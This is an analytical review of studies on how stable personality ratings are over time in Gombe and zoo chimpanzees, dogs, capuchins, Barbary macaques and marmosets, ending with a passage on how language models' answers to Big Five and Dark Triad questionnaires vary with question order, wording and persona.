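In July and August 1973, seven students and postdoctoral researchers rated 24 chimpanzees of the Kasekela community at Gombe. They had known the animals for several months to several years. They used the Emotions Profile Index (EPI), in which the rater picks, from pairs of emotions, the one that better describes the animal. The choices add up to eight scores, including timid, gregarious and "dyscontrolled" (roughly, impulsive).

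Weiss and colleagues collected the second set of ratings from Tanzanian field assistants, starting in October 2010. These covered 128 chimpanzees, including all 24 from 1973. The assistants filled in the 24-adjective form in Swahili. Weiss and colleagues dropped five adjectives on which the raters did not agree and combined the other 19 into six traits. They took the grouping from studies of captive chimpanzees because the grouping in the Gombe data depended on the statistical method.

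The two instruments also score animals differently. On the EPI, choosing "timid" over another emotion raises one score at the expense of another, so the scores describe the balance of emotions within an animal. With the instrument used in 2010, an assistant could give the same animal a high score on everything.

Each number below is the correlation, across the 24 chimpanzees, between a 1973 score and a 2010 trait. Statistically significant values are in bold.

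| 1973 score | Dominance | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustful | −0.34 | −0.16 | 0.32 | **0.41** | −0.40 | −0.12 |
| Distrustful | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.19 | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Timid | **−0.65** | **−0.59** | 0.38 | −0.02 | −0.22 | **−0.53** |
| Aggressive | 0.38 | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.24 | **0.41** | 0.15 |
| Controlled | −0.38 | −0.11 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.39 |
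| Dyscontrolled | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.31 | 0.07 |
| Gregarious | 0.29 | **0.51** | −0.13 | **0.50** | 0.08 | **0.51** |
| Depressed | 0.03 | −0.22 | −0.15 | **−0.43** | −0.02 | −0.35 |

With 24 animals, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and nine of the 48 do. If the two sets of ratings were unrelated, two or three would reach it by chance on average (48 × 0.05 = 2.4). If the 48 tests were also independent, fewer than one in a thousand such studies would find nine or more.

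The nine significant results are not independent, which makes a cluster of them more likely. Timid accounts for three of the nine and gregarious for another three. The 2010 traits also overlap. The adjective groups closest to dominance and openness correlated at 0.64, so a chance pattern in the 1973 timid scores could have produced several significant results at once.

The strongest correlation, −0.65 between timid and dominance (95% confidence interval about −0.33 to −0.83), is the only one that would remain significant after dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The three weakest (0.41, 0.41 and −0.43) only just pass the ordinary threshold, and the interval for a value of 0.41 runs from about 0.01 to 0.70. Chance alone would produce about three results like these. *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success* (Weiss, Feldblum and colleagues, 2023), a later study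 of the Gombe males, cites the 1973 comparison as evidence of long-term stability, giving the example that trustful correlated significantly only with agreeableness. But that correlation is one of the three weakest, and trustful correlated almost as strongly with neuroticism (−0.40, *p* = 0.055).

### Expected correlations that did not appear

Weiss and colleagues judged six of the nine significant correlations consistent with research on people, in which, for example, gregariousness is part of extraversion. They explained the two involving openness by the wording of the questionnaire, which defines "curious" partly as an interest in other chimpanzees' affairs. They had not expected the ninth, between gregarious and agreeableness, but suggested that both scores reflect the quality of an animal's social life. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing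 the results.

They also name six correlations that should have appeared and did not:

| 1973 score | 2010 trait | Expected direction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Dominance | Positive | 0.38 |
| Distrustful | Agreeableness | Negative | −0.08 |
| Controlled | Conscientiousness | Positive | 0.12 |
| Controlled | Neuroticism | Negative | −0.04 |
| Dyscontrolled | Conscientiousness | Negative | 0.04 |
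| Dyscontrolled | Neuroticism | Positive | −0.31 |

The first correlation came close. Weiss and colleagues expected it because higher-ranking males had scored as more aggressive in 1973. They call both dyscontrolled correlations negligible, but one was −0.31, which is fairly large and in the opposite direction from what they expected. Six of the 12 correlations they expected reached significance.

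The paper describes the evidence that related scores agree as good, and the evidence that unrelated scores don't as excellent. The second judgement seems too generous. Gregarious correlated about equally with extraversion, agreeableness and openness, so it did not distinguish between them. And a study of 24 animals will miss a true correlation of 0.40 about half the time, so the many non-significant correlations are weak evidence that the scores were unrelated.

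Measurement error probably hid some real agreement. The averaged 2010 scores for the Kasekela community had reliabilities from 0.35 for neuroticism to 0.53 for openness. Even if the 1973 scores had contained no error, the error in the 2010 scores would limit correlations to 0.71 for dominance, 0.63 for conscientiousness and 0.59 for neuroticism. Conscientiousness had no significant correlation with any 1973 score, but a true correlation of 0.60 would have appeared as only 0.38 and missed the significance threshold. The timid–dominance correlation is close to the 0.71 limit, though it is probably an overestimate because it is the largest of 48.

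### Sex differences and a notorious female

A correlation between the two sets of ratings could come from sex differences rather than stable differences between individuals. In 1973 the raters scored females as more timid, trustful and depressed than males, and less gregarious. The 2010 raters may also have scored the sexes differently. With equal numbers of males and females and a gap of 1.5 within-sex standard deviations on both scores, the correlation would be 0.36 even if the scores were unrelated within each sex. Weiss and colleagues report the correlations for both sexes together. A gap on dominance is plausible, since Rawlings and colleagues found higher dominance scores in males at both waves.

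A single unusual animal can also have a large effect. The 24 included Passion, who in her 1973 profile was more aggressive, depressed and distrustful than the other females, and less trustful, timid, controlled and gregarious. From 1975, she and her daughter Pom killed and ate at least four infants of other females. One animal singled out after the killings can't establish that the EPI predicts behaviour, though Buirski and Plutchik present her case as a sign that it can in *Measurement of deviant behavior in a Gombe chimpanzee* (1991).

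Passion's case also complicates the comparison with 2010. Field assistants who remembered the killings would probably have rated her low on agreeableness. That would raise the correlations of agreeableness with gregarious and trustful and lower its correlation with depressed, which are the three significant correlations for agreeableness. If the other 23 animals showed no correlation and Passion lay three standard deviations from their average on both scores, the correlation for all 24 would be 0.27. At four standard deviations it would be 0.40. Her scores are unlikely to fully explain the three correlations, because they should also have strengthened the correlation between distrustful and agreeableness, which was only −0.08.

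The article gives no correlations without Passion. Weiss, Feldblum and colleagues did test the effect of excluding Pax, a male who was severely injured when young and stayed low-ranking all his life. Among 19 males, each standard deviation increase in rated dominance was associated with a peak rank score 0.099 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without Pax, the difference fell to 0.052, and its confidence interval included zero.

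### Ratings made from memory

Weiss and colleagues treat the correlations as evidence that the traits are stable over decades, since the two sets of ratings were made 37 years apart. But the behaviour rated was closer together in time, because an assistant who filled in a form in 2010 was judging a chimpanzee over all the years he had known it. Of the 128 chimpanzees, 65 had died before the second set of ratings began, about 71% of them at least ten years earlier.

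The share of dead animals was almost certainly higher among the 24 from 1973. Most chimpanzees at Gombe die before they are 40, and one that was 15 in 1973 would have been 52 in 2010. The wider sample included 12 animals that had left Kasekela in the early 1970s to form the Kahama community, which no longer existed by 1977. Unless those animals rejoined Kasekela, the assistants were rating behaviour they had last seen at least 33 years earlier.

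The article doesn't report how far the periods overlap for the 24 chimpanzees, but the assistants' dates of service limit the possible overlap. The first assistant started in late 1969, so none could have known an animal for more than about four years before the 1973 ratings. Half of the 18 assistants started in 1988 or later, so they could only have known animals that survived at least 15 years after the 1973 ratings.

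To work out an animal's age for each rating, Weiss and colleagues took the midpoint of the years in which the assistant knew it. Applying the same method to some imaginary cases shows how widely the gap can vary:

| Assistant worked | Chimpanzee last seen | Midpoint of the years known | Gap from 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2005 | 1977 | 1973 or 1974 | Almost none |
| 1970–2005 | 1990 | 1980 | 7 years |
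| 1970–2005 | 2005 | 1987 or 1988 | About 14 years |
| 1988–2010 | 1998 | 1993 | 20 years |
| 1988–2010 | 2010 | 1999 | 26 years |

The six assistants who had retired or left had known the chimpanzees they rated for 11.4 years on average. If an assistant first met an animal in 1970 and knew it for that long, the midpoint of that period would be about 1976, three years after the first ratings. The gap was therefore probably between zero and 20 years for most of the 24 animals, and it would have differed between raters of the same animal.

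For a chimpanzee that died in the mid-1970s, the two sets of ratings cover much the same years, so comparing them mainly measures how well two groups of raters agree. The 1973 raters were foreign students and researchers choosing between pairs of emotions, while the 2010 raters were Tanzanian field assistants scoring adjectives in Swahili. Their agreement supports the view that both groups were seeing something real in the animals, but it does not show stability over 37 years.

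Long delays did not seem to make the raters agree less. The median reliability of a single rater's scores was 0.20 for both 57 dead chimpanzees and 49 living ones. Four older, retired assistants had a median of 0.25, compared with 0.16 for five younger assistants who were still working. But raters can agree about a dead animal because they have heard the same stories about it, and an animal's later life can affect how they remember its youth. A male who became the highest-ranking in his community might get a high dominance score from a rater who had also known him as a nervous adolescent.

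Ratings over such long periods also hide change. The assistants who rated the 28 males in the study by Weiss, Feldblum and colleagues had known them for 15.7 years on average. The males' average age was 11.3 when the assistants first observed them and 27.0 at the last observation. Each male got a single score per trait for both adolescence and adulthood, so one who grew much bolder would get an intermediate score.

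The same study does provide evidence that these ratings reflect behaviour. It calculated rank from 6,153 submissive calls (pant-grunts) recorded between 1978 and 2015. Males with higher dominance ratings tended to hold higher rank at any age. They also fathered more offspring, even after adjustment for rank. The ratings and the behavioural records are not fully independent, since the field assistants helped to collect the records and would have known which males outranked which. The results support the ratings as a description of a male's adult life, but don't show whether his personality was the same in 1973.

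### One chimpanzee rated twice in three days

One assistant at Gombe accidentally rated the same chimpanzee twice, and the two forms correlated at 0.66. This is the closest the study comes to testing the ratings without any real change in the animal. The chimpanzee belonged to the Mitumba community, so it was not one of the 24 from 1973.

With that much noise after three days, a difference on a few adjectives after 37 years needs no special explanation. But the case doesn't show how large such differences usually are, because it involves only one of 18 raters and one of 128 animals. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.66 across 24 items runs from about 0.35 to 0.84, and even that assumes the items are independent, although adjectives such as "curious" and "inquisitive" are related.

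The 0.66 also differs from the other correlations in the study because it compares ratings of one animal across 24 adjectives, whereas test-retest reliability compares many animals on one trait. If an assistant thinks that nearly all chimpanzees are sociable and few are reckless, his ratings of two different animals will correlate too, so some of the 0.66 may come from his view of chimpanzees in general. The correlation also wouldn't change if all his scores shifted by the same amount.

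The assistant may have remembered some of his earlier answers, which would raise the figure. Each of the assistants rated between 21 and 43 chimpanzees, so tiredness or boredom could have lowered it, as might the five unreliable adjectives that Weiss and colleagues later dropped. If each of the 18 assistants had repeated five forms, the study would have had 90 pairs and a usable estimate of test-retest reliability.

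### From ratings to counts of behaviour

Even when two waves use different questionnaires, both rely on people's judgements of character. Murray and Diaz (2025), in *Long-term stability of chimpanzee personality*, compared ratings with behaviour codings, which are records of what the animals did. Their first wave collected behaviour codings and ratings on an adapted Madingley Questionnaire for 59 zoo chimpanzees. That wave is probably the study that Times Higher Education described, in which Murray spent 1,000 hours watching 59 chimpanzees at Chester, London and Twycross zoos. She scored each one from 1 to 7 on 28 characteristics and asked the keepers to do the same.

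A statistical grouping of the first-wave ratings produced five traits: submissiveness, extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness and openness. The first-wave codings formed five other groups, which Murray and Diaz named grooming, play, sociability, aggression and responsibility. The second wave, 25 years later, used codings for 19 chimpanzees. These codings formed three groups: popularity, sociability and influence. Only 11 animals were in both waves.

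Murray and Diaz predicted that the first-wave ratings would not correlate with the second-wave codings, because the two methods measure different things. They also predicted that the codings from the two waves would correlate with each other. The results largely supported the first prediction and supported the second, particularly for sociability. The abstract gives no coefficients for either result.

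It would be easy to read the first result as showing that the chimpanzees' personalities had changed. But a correlation between different instruments depends on more than stability. If whatever is peculiar to each instrument is unrelated to everything else, then approximately:

expected *r* = stability × overlap × √(reliability at wave 1 × reliability at wave 2)

Stability is the true correlation of the trait over time, and overlap is the true correlation between what the two instruments measure at the same time. Suppose the ratings have a reliability of 0.70 and the codings 0.80. If the chimpanzees keep exactly the same order for 25 years but the overlap is 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.37. The expected correlation is also 0.37 if the instruments measure exactly the same thing but the stability is 0.5, so the correlation over time can't be used to tell whether the trait changed or the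 instruments measure different things.

*Personality, cognition and behavior in chimpanzees* reports that most studies comparing ratings with codings find only partial agreement where the two should agree, and have great difficulty showing that unrelated measures differ. The later correlation is therefore best compared with the correlation between ratings and codings within the first wave. If that was also about 0.37, a value of 0.37 after 25 years would suggest hardly any change. Formal tests of measurement invariance would not work here because they need the same items at both waves.

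The small number of animals further weakens the first result. With 11 animals, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be significant, and if the true correlation were 0.37, the sample would reach that threshold only about one time in five. The prediction that ratings and codings would not correlate was therefore very likely to succeed whether the two are unrelated or moderately related.

The agreement between codings is better evidence of stability because the correlations had to be large to be significant, but for the same reason they may be overestimates. With 11 animals, an observed correlation of 0.60 has a confidence interval from about zero to 0.88. Five groups of codings at the first wave and three at the second give 15 possible comparisons, of which about one would be significant by chance. Sociability appears in both lists, but it may not have been based on the same behaviours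 each time.

Counts could be similar after 25 years even if the chimpanzees' personalities had changed. An animal's sociability depends partly on its companions. Two chimpanzees that spend much of the day together will both score as sociable, and will do so again 25 years later if they are still together. Their scores depend on each other, so 11 animals from one group provide less information than 11 from separate groups. A stable enclosure or routine could also keep scores similar over time.

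Behaviour counts are not necessarily more reliable than ratings. Weiss, Feldblum and colleagues cite an average repeatability of 0.37 for behavioural measures across many species, and *Personality links with lifespan in chimpanzees* cites evidence that ratings of chimpanzees are more reliable than behaviour codings. The codings in the zoo study were probably more repeatable than the 0.37 average, since measures with reliability that low would rarely correlate at 0.60.

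Some real change is still possible. The 11 animals lived another 25 years, so many of them were probably young at the first wave, and a playful juvenile may become a quiet adult. The survivors may also have been an unusual group, since Weiss, Feldblum and colleagues cite evidence that agreeable male chimpanzees live longer. If the survivors varied less in agreeableness than the original 59, correlations involving that trait would be lower.

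Murray and Diaz argue that ratings describe an individual more fully because they capture intelligence, apprehension, excitability and gentleness, which the codings do not. That may be right, but poor ratings would also correlate weakly with later behaviour. The Gombe males' dominance scores did relate to rank and offspring, which is some evidence that ratings are not poor in general. For the zoo chimpanzees, a second set of ratings on the Madingley Questionnaire would be more informative. It would show whether the animals had kept their order on the original traits, and comparing it with the second-wave codings would show how far the two methods agree about the same animals at the same age.

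## Stability in dogs and monkeys: age, interval and method

The chimpanzee studies each compared two assessments of between 11 and 51 animals, too few to show why some personality scores are more stable than others. A meta-analysis, which combines many studies into one weighted average, is more likely to show this. *The repeatability of behaviour* (Bell, Hankison and Laskowski, 2009) pooled 114 studies of many species and found an average stability of 0.37. *Personality in nonhuman primates* (Freeman and Gosling, 2010) averaged eight studies of monkeys and apes and found 0.58. *Personality Consistency in Dogs* (Fratkin, Sinn and colleagues, 2013) pooled 31 studies of dogs and found 0.43.

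### Three averages that measure different things

These figures come from different kinds of measures taken over different intervals, so they don't show that primates have the most stable personalities, followed by dogs. Bell and colleagues mostly pooled measures of behaviour, in categories as varied as courtship, foraging and migration. Freeman and Gosling averaged results for broad traits such as confidence and excitability, which combine several items and so contain less noise. Most studies of rank-order stability in monkeys and apes have covered a year and a half or less, while the dog studies had an average interval of 21 weeks.

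The studies also use different coefficients. Bell and colleagues used repeatability, the share of the total variation in a behaviour that comes from consistent differences between individuals. If every animal's score shifts by the same amount between tests, repeatability as biologists usually calculate it falls, but a correlation does not change.

The method of averaging can reverse the comparison between dogs and other animals. A fixed-effect average assumes that all the studies estimate one true value, so the largest studies dominate it. A random-effects average allows the true value to differ between studies and gives small ones more weight. For dogs, the random-effects average is 0.43 and the fixed-effect average is 0.29. Fratkin and colleagues describe the 0.37 for other animals as a fixed-effect figure. Dogs look more consistent than other animals if 0.43 is compared with 0.37, but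 less consistent if the two fixed-effect averages are compared. The random-effects average suits the dog studies better, because their results differ far more than chance would produce, but it should not be compared with the 0.37.

### Puppies and adult dogs

The 31 dog studies contained 822 correlations between two assessments, 114 of them negative. Researchers first tested the dogs at ages from 3 weeks to nearly 6 years and retested them 3 days to 224 weeks later. Most studies used ratings, but the raters usually did not live or work with the dog. A typical rater watched a dog in a set test and scored, for instance, how playfully it behaved with a rag.

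The studies used 213 different trait names, which Fratkin and colleagues sorted into six broad traits. The table gives the average correlation for each, with its 95% confidence interval. "Puppies" are dogs under 12 months old at the first test.

| Trait | All dogs | First tested as puppies | First tested as adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 0.50 (0.30 to 0.65) | 0.51 (0.28 to 0.68) | 0.49 (0.27 to 0.67) |
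| Sociability | 0.47 (0.22 to 0.66) | 0.42 (−0.06 to 0.75) | 0.47 (0.17 to 0.69) |
| Submissiveness | 0.42 (0.36 to 0.48) | 0.43 (0.36 to 0.49) | −0.13 (−0.73 to 0.59) |
| Fearfulness | 0.39 (0.30 to 0.48) | 0.24 (0.12 to 0.36) | 0.51 (0.31 to 0.66) |
| Activity | 0.36 (0.25 to 0.46) | 0.26 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 (0.30 to 0.66) |
| Responsiveness to training | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.39) | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.28) | 0.48 (0.15 to 0.72) |
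| All traits | 0.43 (0.35 to 0.50) | 0.30 (0.19 to 0.41) | 0.51 (0.39 to 0.61) |

Across all ages, the differences between traits could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.25). In adults, five of the six traits fall between 0.47 and 0.51, and the figure for the sixth, submissiveness, comes from a single study. The traits differ significantly only in puppies. The low overall figure for responsiveness to training therefore seems to come from the puppies, and doesn't show that the trait is unstable in dogs generally.

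Some of the puppy figures are also weak. The 0.51 for aggression comes from only two studies. Sociability averages 0.42, almost the same as the 0.43 for submissiveness, although the abstract lists sociability among the least consistent traits in puppies. The difference is that the sociability estimate is much less precise.

The overall gap between puppies and adults is significant (*p* = 0.01), which matters to organisations that choose guide dogs or police dogs by testing puppies. Five studies tested dogs as puppies and again as adults, and their average correlation was 0.40 (0.14 to 0.60), so a puppy's score would account for about 16% of the variation between the adult dogs. Fratkin and colleagues conclude that the blanket view that puppy tests do not work needs reconsidering. A correlation of 0.40 could help an organisation choosing among many puppies, but a family choosing one pet would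 learn little from it.

### How much the interval matters

Fratkin and colleagues also divided the studies by the time between the two tests:

| Interval | First tested as puppies | First tested as adults |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 weeks | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.60 (0.49 to 0.70) |
| 10 to 24 weeks | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.48) | 0.53 (0.25 to 0.73) |
| Over 24 weeks | 0.39 (0.19 to 0.56) | 0.32 (0.06 to 0.55) |

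In adults the correlation falls as the interval grows, and the difference between the shortest and longest intervals is significant (*p* = 0.03). In puppies it rises, but not significantly. Adults are far more consistent than puppies over a few weeks, but there is no sign that they are more consistent over half a year or more.

Noisy puppy tests could explain part of this pattern. If no dog's character changed within ten weeks, the top row of the table would show only the reliability of the tests, 0.25 for puppies and 0.60 for adults. The highest possible correlation between a puppy test and an adult test would then be √(0.25 × 0.60), or 0.39, which happens to equal the puppies' figure for intervals over 24 weeks. Puppies do change in ten weeks, so the assumption is too strict, but a low correlation between a puppy test and later behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that the dog's character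 changed.

The same reasoning gives a corrected correlation of 0.32 ÷ 0.60, or 0.53, for adults over the longest intervals. Adult dogs are unlikely to change more than growing puppies, so probably either the adult figure, which comes from only four studies, is too low, or those studies differed from the others in some other way.

A separate analysis treated the interval as a continuous variable. The predicted correlation starts at 0.39 and drops by 0.002 for each week between tests, or about 0.10 a year. At that rate it would reach zero in under four years, but the longest study (van den Berg and colleagues, 2006) still had an average correlation of 0.41 after 224 weeks. The interval accounted for only about 2% of the variation between correlations. The *p*-value below 0.001 makes the result look more certain than it is, because the analysis treated 788 correlations as separate observations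 although they came from no more than 31 studies.

### Repeating the same test

Repeating the same test affected the correlation more clearly than the interval did. The average correlation was 0.49 (0.42 to 0.56) when the two tests were identical and 0.27 (0.16 to 0.37) when they only measured a similar trait (*p* = 0.001). If dogs in both sets of studies were equally stable and the tests equally reliable, the ratio of these figures implies an overlap of about 0.55 between two different tests of the same trait. This supports the suspicion that the zoo chimpanzees' ratings and behaviour counts correlated poorly after 25 years because the methods differ.

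Some of the gap may come from the setting. A shelter might test a dog in its kennels and later send the new owner a questionnaire, which changes the test, the rater and the dog's surroundings at once. Fratkin and colleagues could not separate these effects, and warn that the influences they examined are probably confounded.

Ratings and counts of behaviour had the same average consistency, 0.42, when researchers used one method at both tests. Combining several measures into one score did not improve consistency. One type of measure averaged 0.40 and the other 0.45, but the article's text and table differ on which was higher. Combined measures should in theory be more consistent, but researchers may have combined behaviours that did not belong together, and in many of the studies they never checked.

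### Capuchins rated by changing observers

The dog meta-analysis compares short and long intervals in different dogs, usually in different studies. In *Personality Structure, Sex Differences, and Temporal Change and Stability*, Manson and Perry (2013) followed the same wild monkeys at three ages. Between 2002 and 2011, 51 observers rated white-faced capuchins at Lomas Barbudal in Costa Rica on 26 pairs of opposites, such as "sociable vs. solitary". Each observer had worked there for at least a year and rated each monkey only once, so a monkey's scores at different ages came from different people. This meant that raters could not raise the correlation between ages by repeating their own earlier mistakes.

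The study includes 240 monkeys, but only 21 had ratings from at least three observers at each of three ages: 6 to 8, 8 to 10 and 10 to 12 years, which cover late adolescence and early adulthood. Manson and Perry dropped two items that puzzled the observers. For the other 24, the average correlation was 0.63 between the first two ages, 0.56 between the last two and 0.41 between the first and last. This decline over time comes from one set of animals rated on one questionnaire, so differences between studies can't explain it. The intervals are only approximate because a monkey rated just before and just after its eighth birthday contributed to two neighbouring age groups.

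Stability varied widely between items. The correlation between the youngest and oldest ages was 0.74 for "domineering", the highest of all, 0.70 for "reciprocating", −0.04 for "tolerant" and −0.30 for "reactive". With 21 animals, a correlation needs to reach about 0.43 to be significant, and 15 of the 24 items did.

Manson and Perry grouped the items into five traits: extraversion, openness, neuroticism, agreeableness and eccentricity. Over the full interval, the correlation between earlier and later ratings averaged 0.49 and was significant for every trait except neuroticism. They suggest that a monkey's neuroticism depends on temporary social conditions. For example, a young male that moves to a new group may become calmer if he reaches the top rank and more nervous if he does not.

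The reliabilities reported in this study may be too high for many of the monkeys. For "sociable", a single observer's ratings had a reliability of 0.15 and the averaged ratings 0.90. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an average needs 51 observers to reach 0.90. The whole study had 51 observers, but half the monkeys were rated by 12 or fewer. With 12, the reliability would be 0.68.

The single-observer figure may be too low. Ratings of the same monkey spanned 4.5 years on average, so if a monkey really became less sociable, the calculation counted the change as disagreement between observers. The "sociable" ratings also have independent support, since among 38 females they had a correlation of −0.85 with the share of time each female spent alone.

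Observers had to give about 10% of the monkeys a score of 1, 20% a 2, 40% a 3, 20% a 4 and 10% a 5 on every item except "eccentric", so every observer's average was close to 3. This removes differences in leniency, which might explain the changes in the Texas chimpanzees, but it also hides any change shared by the whole population. A monkey's score could also change only because other monkeys had changed. Manson and Perry point out that each observer compared the animals with a different set of others, so the correlations may understate how stable the monkeys were.

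The capuchin study reports that older adults were less open and agreeable and more eccentric than younger ones. But this finding comes from comparing different monkeys at different ages, not from following the 21 animals over time. In chimpanzees and people, by contrast, older individuals are more agreeable.

### Barbary macaques rated by the same two people

In *Personality in Barbary macaques (Macaca sylvanus)*, Konečná, Weiss and colleagues (2012) used the same raters for both sets of ratings. Konečná and a student watched a group of semi-free-ranging macaques in Gibraltar through two mating seasons, 2007–2008 and 2008–2009. At the end of each season they independently rated the animals on 51 items, using a scale from 1 to 7. Twenty-three macaques, 17 of them female, had ratings from both seasons.

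The correlations over this interval of about a year were much higher than those for the capuchins. As with the Texas chimpanzees, the ceiling is the highest correlation that measurement error allows.

| Trait | Reliability, season 1 | Reliability, season 2 | Ceiling | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Activity/excitability | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
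| Friendliness | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Opportunism | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The correlations for two of the four traits are above their ceiling, probably because the same two raters repeated some of their errors in the second season. The excess is small, and with 23 animals the confidence interval for the correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.73 to 0.95, so chance could also explain it. Either way, the macaques probably changed very little in a year, but the correlations can't show the exact amount.

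Konečná and colleagues also asked whether it was confidence or social rank that lasted. They worked out each macaque's rank from records of which animals gave way to which. Confidence and rank were closely correlated, at about 0.85 in both seasons. In a statistical model that included both measures from both seasons, confidence in the first season was still directly linked to confidence in the second (0.28), while the direct link between the ranks was not significant (0.11). They conclude that stable confidence could explain stable rank but not the reverse.

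A sample of 23 animals is small for that conclusion. The confidence intervals for the two direct links overlap (0.13 to 0.44 and −0.06 to 0.27). The two raters had also recorded the encounters that determined rank, so when they scored the animals for confidence, they already knew which ones gave way.

Konečná and colleagues converted each season's scores to a scale with an average of zero, so their study can't show whether the average macaque changed. Neither monkey study therefore measured mean-level change in the same animals over time.

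### When the same name covers a different trait

Both monkey studies assume, without testing it, that the items group together in the same way at every age or season. Konečná and colleagues worked out their four traits from the second season's ratings and used them to score both seasons. Manson and Perry based their five traits on ratings from all years together.

In a study of marmosets, small South American monkeys, thirteen animals took a battery of behavioural tests twice, four years apart. They largely kept their rank order on two traits, with intraclass correlations of 0.86 and 0.72. But one group of behaviours from the second round of tests matched a group from the first that had a different name.

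Suppose, for example, that the first battery produced traits called "boldness" and "exploration", and that four years later "exploration" consisted mostly of behaviours that had made up "boldness". Comparing the two "exploration" scores might then suggest that the animals had changed, even if each one behaved exactly as before. Matching the groups by their behaviours instead would show high stability, but of a tendency that had been given two names. In both cases, it would be misleading to claim that "exploration is stable". The marmosets' scores can support only claims about particular behaviours in particular tests.

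Thirteen animals are also too few to tell a real change in structure from chance. In a sample that small, two unrelated behaviours can easily have a correlation of 0.5 in one battery and −0.5 in the next, which is enough to move a behaviour from one group to another. The ICCs are uncertain as well. If they behave like ordinary correlations, the confidence interval for 0.72 runs from about 0.3 to 0.9.

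The same trait name can also mean different things in different studies. Konečná and colleagues scored their macaques a second time with groupings from rhesus macaques, a related species. The rhesus version of confidence had a correlation of 0.97 with their own, but rhesus "dominance" correlated with all of their traits: 0.72 with opportunism, 0.70 with confidence, 0.65 with activity/excitability and −0.62 with friendliness. Capuchin "extraversion" includes being domineering, assertive and not fearful, which in the Texas chimpanzees would count mostly as dominance. In the dog meta-analysis, "playfulness" counts as sociability in one study, while play with a handler counts as responsiveness to training in another. Averages for a named trait across studies are therefore partly averages of different traits.

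### Which influences are well supported

Measurement method has the best-supported influence on stability. Using an identical test both times nearly doubled the correlation in dogs, and that comparison draws on most of the 31 studies. The effect of age at first measurement is also well supported in dogs, at least over short intervals, although noisier tests of puppies could produce much of it. The primate studies add little evidence about age because few of them followed animals from infancy.

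Stability probably declines as the interval grows, as it did in adult dogs and the 21 capuchins, but the evidence doesn't establish a rate. The chimpanzees in Texas kept their order on dominance over ten years about as well as measurement error allowed, while ratings on some capuchin items showed no trace of the original order after about four years.

The evidence for differences between traits comes from even fewer animals. Dominance or confidence had the highest long-term correlation in the Texas chimpanzees and the Barbary macaques, and "domineering" had the highest among the capuchin items. This agreement across three species could mean that boldness towards others is an unusually lasting part of a primate's character, or that rank is easy to see, so that different observers agree about it and the same observers remember it.

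## Language models answering the same questionnaire many times

At Gombe, the only evidence of how much a rater's scores vary when the animal has not changed came from one form that an assistant accidentally filled in twice. With a language model, researchers can repeat a questionnaire hundreds of times and change one detail of the procedure at a time. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) collected more than two million answers this way for *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour.

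### The PERSIST experiments

Tosato and colleagues call their procedure PERSIST. Their methods section lists 29 models from eight families, although the abstract gives 25. The models with published sizes had between 1 billion and 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Most of the experiments used 23 models, of which 19 had fewer than 50 billion parameters. The other four were Meta's Llama 3.1 at 70 and 405 billion and two of Alibaba's Qwen models at 72 and 235 billion. The DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Claude models were used only in the experiment on reasoning.

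Each model rated how well 71 statements applied to it, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Of these, 44 came from the Big Five Inventory, such as "Is talkative", and 27 came from the Short Dark Triad, which covers Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). Some of the statements make little sense for software, so the researchers also wrote versions for language models. "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects", and "I have never gotten into trouble with the law" became "Upholding the law is vital for society", which is an opinion rather than a claim about past behavior. About a fifth of the statements are the same in both versions.

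For each statement, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the answers across runs (usually 250). The table shows how this spread changed in each experiment.

| What differed | Temperature | Effect on the spread of answers to a question |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the questions (250 random orders) | 0 | Above 0.3 even in the largest models; smaller in larger models |
| Wording (100 paraphrases), compared with order | 0 | Wording moved the four large models more; no clear difference in the 19 small ones |
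| Earlier questions and answers kept or dropped | 0 | Keeping them steadied the four large models and unsettled the small ones |
| Statements adapted to language models, compared with the originals | 0 | No clear difference |
| Persona in the instructions, compared with a plain assistant | 0 | Less for a Buddhist monk and a teacher, more for a person with schizophrenia, no clear difference for an antisocial person |
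| Reasoning before answering, on or off | 0.6 | More with reasoning |

At a temperature of 0, asking "Is talkative" on its own 250 times should produce the same digit every time. The spread in the main experiment comes from the text before the question. Each model answered the questions one after another in a single conversation, and the order changed with each run, so different questions and answers came before "Is talkative". Tosato and colleagues note that reordering has an effect only when the model can see this history. Their main result therefore measures sensitivity to question order, not variation between random seeds.

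### What a standard deviation of 0.3 means

Larger models gave steadier answers, but Tosato and colleagues stress that the standard deviation stayed above 0.3 even in models with over 400 billion parameters. Only one model of that size, Llama 3.1 405B, ran at temperature 0. The two larger DeepSeek models ran only at temperature 0.6, where random sampling also adds to the spread.

A model that answers 5 in nine runs out of ten and 4 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3, and so does a model that answers 1 about once in 180 runs and 5 otherwise. The researchers warn that rare answers, two or three standard deviations from the mean, could appear as sudden shifts in behaviour. For the first model, three standard deviations is 0.9 points, less than one step on the scale. The standard deviation therefore doesn't show whether a model makes the kind of sudden shift they have in mind, as the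 second model does.

Averaging over 71 questions hides a similar difference. An average standard deviation of about 0.3 could come from a model whose answers vary slightly on every question, or from one that never changes its answer to 50 questions and has a standard deviation of 1 on the other 21.

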